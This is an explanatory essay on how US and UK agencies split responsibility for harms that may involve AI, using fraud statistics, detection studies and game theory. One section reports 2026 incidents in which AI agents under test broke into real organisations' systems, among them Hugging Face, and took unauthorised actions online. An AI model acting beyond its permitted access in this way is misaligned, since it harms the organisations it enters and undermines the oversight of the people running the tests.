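# Which agency is responsible for a harm when it is unclear whether AI is involved

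## What makes a harm one agency's job?

Governments divide the work of preventing and punishing harm among many agencies. In the United States, one agency oversees medicines, another polices dishonest business, and state bodies decide who may work as a doctor or therapist. Each can act only where a law gives it jurisdiction, which is the legal power to investigate or act on a given product, person or kind of conduct. Most harms fit this division easily. For example, the drug regulator handles a contaminated drug and the consumer regulator handles a dishonest salesman.

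Harms that involve artificial intelligence (AI), or that may involve it, often don't fit neatly within one agency's responsibilities. Sometimes nobody can say at first whether an AI system played any part, and sometimes everyone agrees that it did, but the product is so new that no legal category clearly covers it. Chatbots, which are programs that simulate human conversation, raise both problems, and it is no longer unusual for people to talk to them about their troubles. *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, cites a Pew Research Center survey which found that one in ten American adults use AI chatbots for emotional support or advice, and one in 25 use them for companionship.

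### Five hooks

In a hypothetical case, a recently widowed woman starts messaging an online "counsellor". After some weeks, the counsellor tells her that her antidepressants are holding back her grief and that she should stop taking them, then asks for $3,000 for a place on a healing programme. She stops the tablets, sends the money and ends up in hospital. She never saw or heard the counsellor, and she does not know whether she was writing to a person, a program, or a person using a program.

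Which agency should deal with this case depends on which of its facts one considers first. Legislatures mostly assign authority by subject matter, as the law professors Camacho and Glicksman (2014) explain in *Functional Government in 3-D*, but in their examples "subject matter" can mean an industry (agriculture), an activity (immigration) or a kind of danger (hazards at work). In a case like the woman's, the facts that matter most are the product, the conduct, the actor, the economic sector and the type of injury, any of which can be the basis for an agency's jurisdiction.

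One factor is the type of product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, medical devices and most food in the United States. Under the U.S. Code, the collected federal statutes, a "device" includes any instrument, machine or similar article intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Whether a product counts as a medical device therefore depends largely on its intended use, which is the purpose its maker gives it, as shown by the maker's claims and the product's design. The case would go to the FDA if the company behind the counsellor advertised relief from depression, but perhaps not if it sold "a friend who listens". The lines between products can be very fine. Camacho and Glicksman note that the Department of Agriculture, not the FDA, regulates meat, poultry and processed eggs.

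A business's conduct can make a harm the job of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency. Its Bureau of Consumer Protection collects reports from the public, investigates businesses and sues those that break the law. The FTC's main power comes from section 5 of the FTC Act (*Unfair methods of competition unlawful; prevention by Commission*), which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The ban applies whatever technology the business used, so selling a worthless healing programme on false promises is covered whether a human or a machine made the pitch.

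State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the states, can act on the same basis. Every state and the District of Columbia authorises its attorney general to enforce a consumer-protection statute of this kind, according to Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*, a set of law-course materials. Attorneys general can also demand documents and answers before suing, which most other plaintiffs cannot do. Most of these state laws are civil, though some have criminal provisions, according to *Consumer Protection 101*, a guide from the National Association of Attorneys General.

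The actor hook concerns who did the thing. A licensing board is a state body that decides who may practise a profession and acts against people who practise without a licence. Suppose the counsellor is a man two states away who calls himself a therapist and isn't one. The board may have a case against him even if he charged nothing and believed what he wrote. If the counsellor is software, the board's position is much less clear. In *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care*, the law firm Hogan Lovells advises companies to check whether a chatbot "seems to provide a professional service", and to look at the marketing, the user's experience and any output that implies clinical authority.

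An agency's jurisdiction can also depend on who the actor is. Section 5 exempts banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions and common carriers (businesses such as telephone companies, which must serve the public) from the FTC's power. The FTC may therefore have jurisdiction over a false promise made by one business but not over the same promise made by a bank.

Some agencies oversee a whole economic sector. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates broadcasting, telephone, cable and satellite services that cross state or national borders. If the counsellor first reached the woman through an unwanted text message, that message is a matter for the FCC. Its nearest British counterpart, Ofcom, regulates broadcasting and telecommunications and enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which sets duties for online platforms. An agency of this kind has power over the communication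 channel but may have none over the counselling.

The type of injury is the weakest basis for assigning a harm to an agency. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the main federal agency for investigating crime, can investigate when someone loses money to fraud, including online fraud. If the woman lived in Britain, the data-protection regulator would handle any misuse of the intimate details she typed in. That regulator was the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) until 30 September 2026, when the new Information Commission took over its functions. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport said in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) that the regulator's role and powers had not changed. But the worst thing that happened to the woman, her stay in hospital, does not by itself bring in any agency, because no federal agency has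 general responsibility for people hurt by bad advice. If she had been hurt at work, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration would have had grounds to take the case.

### Not knowing the facts and not knowing the law

When the woman reports what happened, two different things may be unclear, and it is easy to run them together.

Factual uncertainty means not knowing whether an AI system produced or carried out part of what caused the harm. It matters more for some hooks than for others, as the invented case shows.

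| Hook | If a person wrote the messages | If software wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| Product | No device, so probably nothing for the FDA | The FDA, if the maker intended the software to treat an illness |
| Conduct | The FTC or a state attorney general | The same agencies, against whoever ran the software |
| Actor | A licensing board, if the person posed as a therapist | Unclear, because boards license people |
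| Sector | The FCC, if the contact began with an unwanted text | The same |
| Injury | The FBI, for the stolen money | The same, if somebody used the software to steal |

So an FTC lawyer could open a file on the woman's complaint without settling what wrote the messages. An FDA official could hardly start.

Legal uncertainty is different, because everyone knows that an AI was involved but not which legal category its product or conduct falls into. Suppose the company behind the counsellor admits that it is a chatbot. It might still be any of several kinds. Wysa, one of the products that the Congressional Research Service describes, is an anxiety and therapy chatbot with exercises and a button for reaching crisis services. Replika's maker offers it as a companion for anyone "who wants a friend with no judgment, drama, or social anxiety involved". ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant that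 people also confide in. Any of them could in principle produce the sentence "you should stop taking your tablets", and the damage would be the same. The law may well treat the three differently, because their makers gave them different purposes.

The Congressional Research Service warns that the public lacks a clear understanding of the difference between chatbots built for companionship and general-purpose chatbots that people use for companionship. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which make general-purpose chatbots, have said that users can have personal and emotional conversations with their products, although the companies did not design them for emotional support. This is a problem for any rule based on intended use, because how a person uses a chatbot may have little to do with what its maker intended, and a complaint will usually describe only how the person used it.

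The two kinds of uncertainty also call for different remedies. Evidence such as account records, a payment trail or the company's own logs can settle a factual doubt, but however much evidence there is, an agency, a court or a legislature still has to decide whether a companion app is a medical device. Investigators may spend months establishing that the counsellor was a chatbot and then still not know how the law classifies it.

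### Gaps and overlaps

A harm can be the job of one agency, several or none, although people tend to assume "one issue, one agency", as the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal association, observed in announcing a discussion of overlapping jurisdiction. *Designing Agencies*, by the law professor Gersen (2011), describes two choices a legislature makes when it hands out power, which are whether to give authority to one agency or several and whether to cover all of a problem or only part. Agencies overlap when two or more of them have the power to act on a harm. If none has it, there is a gap, which Gersen calls an "underlap" and says scholars have studied far less.

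In the invented case, agencies' responsibilities overlap if the counsellor is a paid app whose maker falsely advertised it as a proven treatment for depression. The FDA could act on the product and the FTC on the advertising. An attorney general could sue under state law, and a licensing board might look into the app's use of the word "counsellor".

Overlap between agencies is not unique to AI. A Department of Justice guide for people contacted by scammers lists both the FTC and the FCC as places to report unwanted calls and texts. Dietary supplements also have two regulators. Under a liaison agreement, the FDA generally handles labelling, safety and quality while the FTC handles advertising, according to the trade group NPA in *FTC oversight of dietary supplement products*. In Camacho and Glicksman's view, two agencies with the same subject need not overlap if their functions differ, for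 example if one sets standards and the other only gathers statistics.

Legislatures sometimes make agencies' responsibilities overlap on purpose. Other overlaps are accidental and occur when a new statutory programme overlaps with an old one. These overlaps can lead agencies to sue each other. The Federalist Society gives the example of two federal regulators, one for energy and one for commodity futures, that went to court over which had jurisdiction.

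Without the money and the advertising, the woman's case becomes a gap that no agency clearly covers. In this version, she uses a free general-purpose chatbot that tells her, in the middle of a long conversation, to stop her medication. Its maker never promised to treat anything, nobody posed as a therapist, and she received no unwanted texts. The product hook is weak because the maker intended no medical use, and the actor hook doesn't apply because no person gave the advice. Nobody stole anything, so the FBI has no fraud to investigate, and the FCC does not supervise what chatbots tell people. The remaining hook is conduct. An ambitious FTC lawyer might argue that releasing a chatbot with so few safeguards was an unfair practice, but a judge might not agree.

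The edges of a gap in jurisdiction are often arguable, so it matters a good deal whether an agency wants the case. Gersen finds only mixed evidence for the common view that agencies always try to expand their jurisdiction, and gives examples of agencies doing the reverse. The Environmental Protection Agency insisted that it had no jurisdiction over greenhouse gases until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2007. The FDA maintained for many years that it had no authority over tobacco, then claimed that it did. An agency may prefer to keep control of what it already has, or to stay out of a field that will bring it controversy and quarrels with other agencies.

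Gersen also points out that doubt about whether two agencies have authority is closely related to doubt about whether neither does. This matters a great deal for unclassified AI products. Until someone decides what the counsellor is, the woman may have four agencies with power over her case or none. The two situations look the same to her, because in both she files a report and waits.

### Having the power and having the job

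Even when the law clearly gives an agency jurisdiction over a harm, that power does not oblige it to act on a particular complaint. An agency owns a harm if it must act first and can be blamed if nobody acts. Several agencies can have jurisdiction over a harm that none of them owns.

*How We Use and Share Your Data*, a page of the cross-border complaint site that consumer agencies share, warns that numerous government agencies will be able to see a complaint but that "it may or may not be accessed by them". Some agencies, it adds, must investigate every complaint, but many sue to protect the public and do not step in for individuals. The FTC is in the second group. It tells military families that it cannot resolve individual complaints, and it uses them to identify and target wider problems. It does this even though Section 5 says that Congress has "empowered and directed" it to prevent deceptive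 practices, which sounds like a duty. If the woman reports to the FTC, her complaint may help build a case against the counsellor's operator a year later, or it may sit unused in a database.

Gersen gives arguments for and against making a single agency responsible. If only one agency has authority, citizens know where to direct a complaint and whom to complain about to Congress. If several have authority, officials may shirk, and it is hard to hold any of them responsible for a failure. The argument against is that agencies that share a field may compete, building up expertise to win more authority, and so serve the legislature better than a single agency with no rival. This second argument seems weaker for a harm that nobody has classified, because agencies compete this way only if they want the work, and the tobacco and greenhouse-gas cases show that they sometimes don't.

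Civil liability, which concerns whether one party must compensate another, is separate from all of this. A court decides it after the injured person or their family sues, and the suit can go ahead before any regulator has worked out whether the product is its responsibility. *AI Companions*, published by the American Action Forum, a policy institute, describes a suit that a mother filed in October 2024, alleging that her teenage son's interactions with Character.AI's chatbot had caused his suicide. An agency can also punish a company without compensating the person who was hurt, although the FTC's lawsuits sometimes end in refunds. The woman in the invented case could sue the counsellor's operator without waiting for an agency, but she would need to find out who the operator was.

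## Can anyone tell, when a report arrives, whether an AI was involved?

Usually no one can tell. The woman in the invented case didn't know whether a person or a program had written to her, and the official who opens her complaint knows only what she put in it. The best national figures on AI and crime come from complaints like hers, so they share this weakness.

### What the FBI counted

The FBI runs the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), a website where people report online crime. Its staff group related complaints and refer them to local, state, federal and foreign law enforcement. In April 2026 the centre's annual report gave losses from AI-related scams for the first time, according to the local television station KTVU (*FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints out of 1,008,597 (2.2%),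 with reported losses of about $893 million out of $20.9 billion (4.3%).

AI-related complaints make up a larger share of losses than of complaints because the average one involved about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Much of that difference probably comes from investment scams, which account for about 70% of the AI-related losses and tend to involve large sums whatever technology the scammer uses.

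The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so the 2.2% figure depends on what victims noticed and thought worth writing down. It does not measure the share of online crime that involves AI. If the woman writes "I think it may have been a chatbot", the FBI's definition covers her complaint even if the counsellor was human. But it would not cover a complaint that said "my online counsellor told me to stop my tablets", even if software wrote all of the counsellor's messages.

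The count can be wrong in both directions. A complaint about a bogus fund that claimed to trade with AI would fit the definition even if the fund used none. But the count probably misses many more cases where a scammer used AI and the victim never realised, so the true figure is probably higher than 2.2%.

The FBI also thinks many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, but its argument is weak. It points out that victims linked about $632 million of investment losses to AI, while total investment losses passed $8 billion. The numbers would look the same if most investment scammers didn't use AI.

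About 6% of investment complaints mention AI, compared with 0.4% for phishing, in which criminals pose as a legitimate company to get personal details, and 0.5% for business email compromise, in which they trick a firm into sending a payment. Yet the FBI warns that chat programs can quickly produce official-sounding emails that appear to come from a company's chief executive. A victim may notice that a fake video of a celebrity recommending shares looks slightly off, but a well-written email has no such signs. These shares are rough, since the breakdown by type of crime covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints, and nobody knows how often criminals used AI in each type.

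Age may matter as well. People aged 60 and over mention AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.7% for people under 18. Older victims may be less likely to suspect AI, or they may fall for different scams.

Each complaint has a single crime type, such as extortion or investment fraud. It can also have an AI label, but the FBI uses that label "for tracking purposes only", and it does not determine where the complaint goes. That seems sensible, given how unreliable the label is.

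### What listeners and viewers can recognise

Experiments suggest that people can't reliably recognise AI-generated voices. When a harm involves a voice, a victim's silence about AI is therefore weak evidence that none was used.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 Americans from recordings. They used a commercial tool from ElevenLabs, which a hired magician had used earlier that year to fake President Biden's voice in calls telling New Hampshire Democrats not to vote. They then recruited 604 listeners online and assigned each listener one of two tasks.

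In one task, 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each voice was real or AI-generated. Half of the clips were real, but the researchers didn't tell them that. The listeners correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the AI clones, where guessing would have scored 50%. About a fifth of the listeners did no better than chance on the clones.

The other 304 people, who had not been told that some voices might be artificial, heard two clips in a row and said whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was a real person and the other was that person's clone, the typical listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. For two different people with similar voices, the figure was 11%. This task is closer to a scam call, because a grandmother who gets one is wondering whether the caller is her grandson and may not think to ask whether the voice is a machine's.

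The clips averaged about five seconds, and listeners did somewhat better with longer ones. The listeners also didn't know the speakers. A real victim may hear a longer call in a voice she knows well, which should help her recognize a fake, but she may also be frightened, which would probably make it harder. Voice cloning has improved since 2024, so listeners would probably do worse if the experiment were repeated today.

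In earlier experiments reviewed by Barrington and colleagues, people could tell real from cloned voices 70% to 80% of the time, but those experiments did not use the best commercial tools. With still photographs of faces, people did no better than chance. With video, viewers barely beat chance in some studies but were right at least 80% of the time in a large study of political speeches, perhaps because politicians are so familiar.

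An official reading a complaint is often worse off than any of these volunteers, because there is no clip of a phone call unless somebody recorded it. There are many software techniques for checking whether a file is genuine, but Barrington and colleagues note that they mostly work after the event and not during a live call. This is a serious limitation for the person who answers the phone, but it matters less to an agency, which always receives the complaint after the event, provided the victim kept a recording.

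### What a detector would add

Suppose an agency runs detection software on every report. The software catches 80% of the reports that involve AI and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. Suppose also that 2% of all reports involve AI, which is close to the FBI's figure.

Out of 1,000 reports, 20 involve AI, and the software flags 16 of them. It also mistakenly flags 98 of the 980 that don't. Of the agency's 114 flagged reports, only 16, or 14%, involve AI.

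Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(AI, given a flag) = (0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.016 / 0.114 ≈ 0.14

Most of the flags are wrong, even though the detector catches 80% of cases, because the false alarms come from a group 49 times as large as the group the agency is looking for. For half of the flags to be correct at the same catch rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.6%.

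The same calculation applies to human listeners. Those in the voice experiment correctly identified 60.8% of the clones but also called 32.6% of the real voices artificial. If 2% of voices were clones, fewer than 4% of the voices that such listeners called artificial would be clones. This estimate is rough, since people might say "AI" less often if they knew that clones were rare.

| Share of reports that involve AI | Share of the software's flags that are right | Share of the listeners' flags that are right |
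|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | 4% |
| 20% | 67% | 32% |
| 50% | 89% | 65% |

How far an agency can trust a flag therefore depends heavily on how common AI is among its reports, which nobody knows. If the FBI's 2.2% is a severe undercount, the same software would be far more useful than the example suggests. The agency couldn't tell from the flags alone whether 2.2% is an undercount unless it knew the software's error rates on its own reports. Makers of detectors can measure error rates on test files, but the rates may differ for the compressed recordings, screenshots and half-remembered conversations that victims send in.

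A detector like this would be a poor way to decide which agency gets a case. If every flagged report went to a specialist AI team, the team would receive about six reports that didn't involve AI for every one that did, and four of the 20 reports that did involve AI would go elsewhere. At the volume of complaints IC3 receives, the detector would produce roughly 99,000 false flags a year. Adding a second detector would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, because about 57% of the reports flagged by both would then involve AI. But two programs trained on similar material are likely to make mistakes on the same files.

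A flag raises the chance that AI was involved from 2% to 14%. That might justify a letter asking a platform for an account's records, but it is much too weak a reason for an agency to turn a victim away or refer her elsewhere.

### Reports of abuse images

Child-protection hotlines have had to sort large amounts of suspected AI material, and for them a mistake can be much more serious. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the hotline takes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from the public and online companies, and helps law enforcement act on them.

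The centre began tracking reports linked to generative AI in January 2023 and counted 4,700 that year. NCMEC's *The work never stops* puts the 2025 count at more than 1.5 million, out of 21.3 million reports in total. Most of the increase came from Amazon's AI business, which sent 1.1 million AI-linked reports containing nothing that anyone could act on. Without them, the AI-linked share of all reports falls from about 7% to about 2%.

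The label also covers several situations. Some reports contain images or videos that NCMEC's staff examined and judged to be AI-generated. Others contain chats or files with some other connection to AI. More than 12,000 reports concerned abuse material found in the data used to train AI systems. A file's presence in training data does not establish whether it depicts a real child.

Investigators urgently need to know whether an image involves a real child, because that child may be in danger now. Finding that AI made the image doesn't settle this. NCMEC's *Generative AI* reports more than 275 direct victims of AI-made abuse material identified in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. Offenders also use AI to alter old abuse images of known victims. A single picture may therefore be a photograph of abuse, an altered picture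 of a real child, or a picture of a child who doesn't exist. Some laws treat real and synthetic images alike, so a prosecutor may not have to establish which kind an image is, but the police still need to know whether there is a child to find.

If hotline staff mistake a photograph for a synthetic image, investigators may stop looking for a real child, which is much worse than wasting time searching for one who doesn't exist. A hotline therefore has good reason to treat doubtful images as real, even if this means many wasted searches. A fraud office might reasonably choose a different threshold.

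The British hotline, the Internet Watch Foundation, also grades the severity of AI videos. More than half of those it tracked in 2025 fell into category A, which can include the most graphic imagery, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025*. Analysts can grade severity from what a video shows, without knowing how it was made. Judging whether a video is synthetic is harder. Trained analysts may well outperform the volunteers who scored no better than chance on photographs of faces, but they will still mislabel some videos.

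### When everyone knows it was an AI, but not whose

In most fraud complaints, a person seems to be involved, and it is unclear whether an AI was too. In July 2026, a company instead faced what seemed to be an AI and was unsure whether a person was also involved.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced on 16 July that it had detected a break-in to its systems earlier that week. It was confident that an AI agent, a program that takes a series of actions on its own, had carried out the whole intrusion, but it did not know which AI model the agent was using (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It had already told law enforcement.

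Five days later OpenAI announced that the models were its own and that the break-in had happened during an internal test, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI didn't say then how long the agent had been inside before anyone detected it. Hugging Face later dated the hacking to between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). By those dates, the public learned whose models were responsible up to 12 days after the hacking began.

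OpenAI's announcement changed the nature of the case. On 16 July it was a break-in by an unknown attacker, and the FBI describes itself as the lead federal agency for investigating such break-ins. By the evening of 21 July the attacker was known to be a major American company that had apparently broken in by accident. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, and The Record noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

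The authorities' response to the breach was scattered, and none of the following steps put one agency in charge. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported on 23 July that the FBI had declined to comment. By 4 August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). In September, senators from both parties sent the company separate demands for information (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*).

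After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing the records of its own security tests on 23 July, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day, staff had found three cases in which the company's models had entered the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic sent notices to the three organisations on 27 July. Unlike Hugging Face, the two it managed to reach had not known that anything had happened.

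The first search also missed a fourth intrusion, which dated from January. Anthropic found it in August and has since notified everyone affected. The intrusion went unidentified for about seven months, even though the company responsible had the evidence in its own files.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the British government, reported on 4 August that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

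OpenAI and Anthropic could eventually say what had happened because they were running the models and had records of the tests. An investigator handling the widow's complaint would want the same kind of record but would first need to know which company to ask, and no such record exists if the counsellor was human.

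## Why do unclear categories delay a response, and by how much?

Unclear categories delay a response mainly because they make it burdensome for an agency to act and safe for it to wait. Legal scholars and game theorists have explained this cause fairly well. The length of the delay is much harder to estimate, because an agency that responds slowly to an unclassified harm usually has other reasons for the delay too.

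### Why agencies leave unclear harms alone

The law professor Buzbee (2003) uses the term "regulatory commons" for a problem that many regulators could address but none is specifically responsible for. The name comes from the common pasture that herders ruin because nobody is responsible for it. Buzbee argues that regulators have little incentive to act on such a problem. They are unlikely to be blamed for a bad situation that already exists, and they may get little credit even if they succeed. They also can't control other regulators, whose later decisions may make their own work useless.

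Suppose an attorney general is considering suing the company behind the widow's counselling app. The case would occupy two lawyers for a year, and much of the settlement might become obsolete if the FDA then decided that the app was a medical device and wrote its own requirements. If the attorney general does nothing, the newspapers will blame the company, and perhaps the FDA, rather than the attorney general.

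The widow's case is not unusual in having several possible regulators. The average US law delegates power to almost three executive agencies, according to research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, an article on how agencies make policy together. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, count fifteen federal agencies involved in food safety. They open with President Obama's joke that the Interior Department handles salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department handles them in salt water.

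They argue that agencies share responsibility partly because this suits legislators. A member of Congress whose committee oversees one of the agencies can claim credit when things go well and blame the other agencies when they don't. Some sharing is a compromise between lawmakers who want different policies, and some is accidental. Once agencies share responsibility, both they and the committees resist giving up any of it.

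Freeman and Rossi also object to calling all of this "redundancy", because agencies share power in different ways. Two agencies may have the same function, as the FTC and the Department of Justice do in enforcing competition law. In other cases, Congress gives each agency a separate piece of a larger problem, makes agencies with different missions cooperate on one task, or requires several agencies to approve the same project. The widow's case looks most like a problem split into separate pieces, because several agencies are responsible for part of it and none is responsible for all of it. Freeman and Rossi think severe fragmentation of this kind can increase the risk to the whole system, and they list inaction among the possible results.

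Gersen suggests that Congress might leave a boundary vague on purpose to make agencies compete for a new field. But judges often try hard to find that only one agency is in charge. In a dispute over air quality around offshore oil rigs, for example, a federal appeals court rejected the idea that the Environmental Protection Agency and the Interior Department both had authority. An agency that spends money on a doubtful claim to authority may therefore lose the field to a rival that spent none.

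### The case for overlap

The classic defence of overlap is Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). Landau describes an airliner that landed safely despite a rudder problem. The pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft, because "a commercial airliner is a very redundant system". On this view, a government agency will also sometimes fail, so it makes sense to have another that can do its work.

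Landau also argued that when officials don't know which policy works, each policy is an experiment, and they can't judge an experiment without something to compare it with. An organisation with only the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors. *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), a post on the defence-purchasing blog Acquisition Talk, quotes Landau at length and applies the argument to the F-35 fighter, a single programme with no rival design to measure it against. The argument fits new AI products rather well. If the FDA and the FTC treated companion chatbots differently for a few years, people could compare the results.

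The insurance argument depends on simple arithmetic. If each of two agencies misses a dangerous product 30% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). But the calculation assumes that each agency tries as hard as it would alone, and officials might try less hard if they know another agency is also checking.

Freeman and Rossi give an example where the insurance should work. If the federal bureau responsible for offshore drilling enforces its safety standards badly, Coast Guard inspectors may still find violations on the same rig. This works because the Coast Guard inspects rigs without first asking whether the bureau will probably handle the problem.

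An agency deciding whether to take on an unclassified chatbot has no such routine. It has to choose to begin, knowing that other agencies could begin instead. Such overlaps are common. Marisam (2011), in *Duplicative Delegations*, found that when separate laws can reasonably be read as giving different agencies the same power, the duplication is generally unintentional or incidental to some other aim. Freeman and Rossi cite Marisam for the view that the most common result is abdication, meaning that agencies leave the shared power unused.

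Whether it helps to give several agencies the same task also depends on how far they share the legislature's aims. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) models a political leader who chooses how many agencies to give a task to, when the agencies have their own preferences and decide how hard to work. Extra agencies help if all of them disagree with the leader. They help less if even one agency is already close to the leader's view, and several may then do worse than one because each relies on the others. So if the FTC is keen to police companion chatbots, giving the same job to three more agencies could make things worse, but if every agency would rather avoid the subject, adding a rival may be worth the expense.

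### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game that models the problem of waiting for somebody else to act. Here, the players are n agencies. Each decides whether to act, at a cost c, without knowing what the others will do. If at least one acts, every agency gets a benefit b, which is larger than c, and further volunteers do not increase it. If none acts, they all get nothing.

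Each agency does best when another one acts. If every agency waits for another to act, none does and they all lose. The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agency can do better by changing only its own choice. When all the agencies are alike and follow the same strategy, each acts with some probability.

Let q be the chance that a given agency holds back. If it acts, it gets b − c for certain. If it holds back, it gets b unless all n − 1 other agencies hold back too, so it can expect b(1 − q^(n−1)). In equilibrium the two choices must be worth the same, since otherwise every agency would pick the better one:

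b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1))

This simplifies to q^(n−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). Nobody acts when all n agencies hold back, and the chance of that is

q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

| Agencies | Chance that a given agency acts, if c/b = 0.5 | Chance that nobody acts, if c/b = 0.2 | If c/b = 0.5 | If c/b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 4% | 25% | 64% |
| 5 | 16% | 13% | 42% | 76% |
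| 13 | 6% | 17% | 47% | 79% |

An agency that knows it is the only one that can act always does, because the benefit exceeds the cost. If acting costs at least half of the benefit, adding a second agency raises the chance that nobody acts by more than adding the next eleven does. Thirteen federal agencies have some part in fighting scams. If acting costs half of the benefit, the chance that nobody acts is only five percentage points higher with thirteen agencies than with five.

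The burden of acting matters more than the number of agencies, and an unclear category adds to that burden. Staff must learn about an unfamiliar product and write a legal theory from scratch, and they may still lose. Suppose there are five agencies, the ratio of burden to benefit (c/b) is 0.5, and each agency has a 75% chance of surviving a challenge to its jurisdiction, independently of the others. Acting is then worth only 75% as much to each agency, so the effective ratio rises to 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. This fairly modest legal doubt raises the chance that no agency acts successfully from 42% to 60%.

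### How well the game describes people, and agencies

Laboratory experiments support part of this. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer at all. The researchers could explain this by adding some random noise to people's choices in the model. In a big group, somebody is likely to volunteer for reasons the simple model leaves out.

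Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once for real money. The benefit was 10 euros and the cost was either 5 or 8. At the lower cost, 67% of the groups of three had a volunteer, close to the 65% the formula predicts. At the higher cost, 41% did, compared with a predicted 28%. All 16 groups of fifteen or more had at least one volunteer, although the formula predicts this for only about 52% of groups of fifteen at the lower cost and 21% at the higher.

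The formula therefore seems much too pessimistic for large groups. But an unclear harm more typically involves two to four agencies, and failure to volunteer was common in laboratory groups of that size. People in groups of three volunteered less when it was expensive, while cost made no significant difference in larger groups.

A sense of purpose may also make team size matter less to whether people volunteer. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 people online to rate forum comments for hate speech. After a first round, each worker could volunteer to rate 30 more comments. If anyone in a team volunteered, the whole team got a bonus of 0.90 euros. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. In a further experiment, the researchers told workers that the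 extra task had no importance beyond the money, and team size then affected volunteering. Workers were also more willing to volunteer if they thought others would, which is hard to explain if they only wanted to leave the work to others.

This is encouraging, since many officials join an agency because they care about its work. Still, a worker can volunteer by clicking a button, while an FTC lawyer has to stay motivated long enough to get a supervisor's approval, a budget and often a vote of the commissioners.

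Real agencies also break the game's assumptions in other ways, some of which help. For example, they can talk to each other. Diekmann concluded that the game has a definite rational answer only when the players can communicate freely, and Diekmann (1993) adds that players usually can't reach an outcome with exactly one volunteer unless they coordinate. A telephone call between two agencies might therefore do more good than an extra statute. Freeman and Rossi describe more formal methods, including duties to consult, written agreements and joint rules. *When we walk in the White House* reports that most joint policymaking in the United States is voluntary, which means that agencies often coordinate without being required to.

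An agency with trained investigators and a broad statute can also act more easily than one with neither, so the others may reasonably expect it to go first. One volunteer is enough in the game, but may not be in practice. In the widow's case, an FTC suit over false advertising might get her money back without making the chatbot's medical advice any safer.

The most important difference for delay is that agencies can wait and see instead of choosing once. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a version in which players watch each other and decide how long to wait for somebody else to act, though everyone is worse off the longer they wait. In an experiment of this kind by Babcock and colleagues, described by Kopányi-Peuker, groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84% of them did, but in around two-thirds of those cases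 the volunteer came forward only in the last moments. An agency facing an unclear harm has no two-minute deadline, so it may wait until there is a scandal, a lawsuit or an election.

### Five intervals

Dividing the time between a harm and an official response into five intervals helps because an unclear category doesn't lengthen them all equally. The intervals can overlap, and an agency may go back to an earlier one.

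| Interval | What an unclear category does | What else causes delay |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the harm | Scatters complaints among agencies, so that none sees a pattern | Victims who don't report |
| Classifying it | Lengthens it directly | Few technical staff; lawyers who disagree |
| Obtaining the power | Adds nothing if an old law fits, but possibly years if it doesn't | Politics; a crowded legislative calendar |
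| Investigating | Adds a dispute over whether the agency may demand records | Hidden identities; weak evidence |
| Deciding | Adds the risk of losing in court over jurisdiction | Staff shortages; split votes; appeals |

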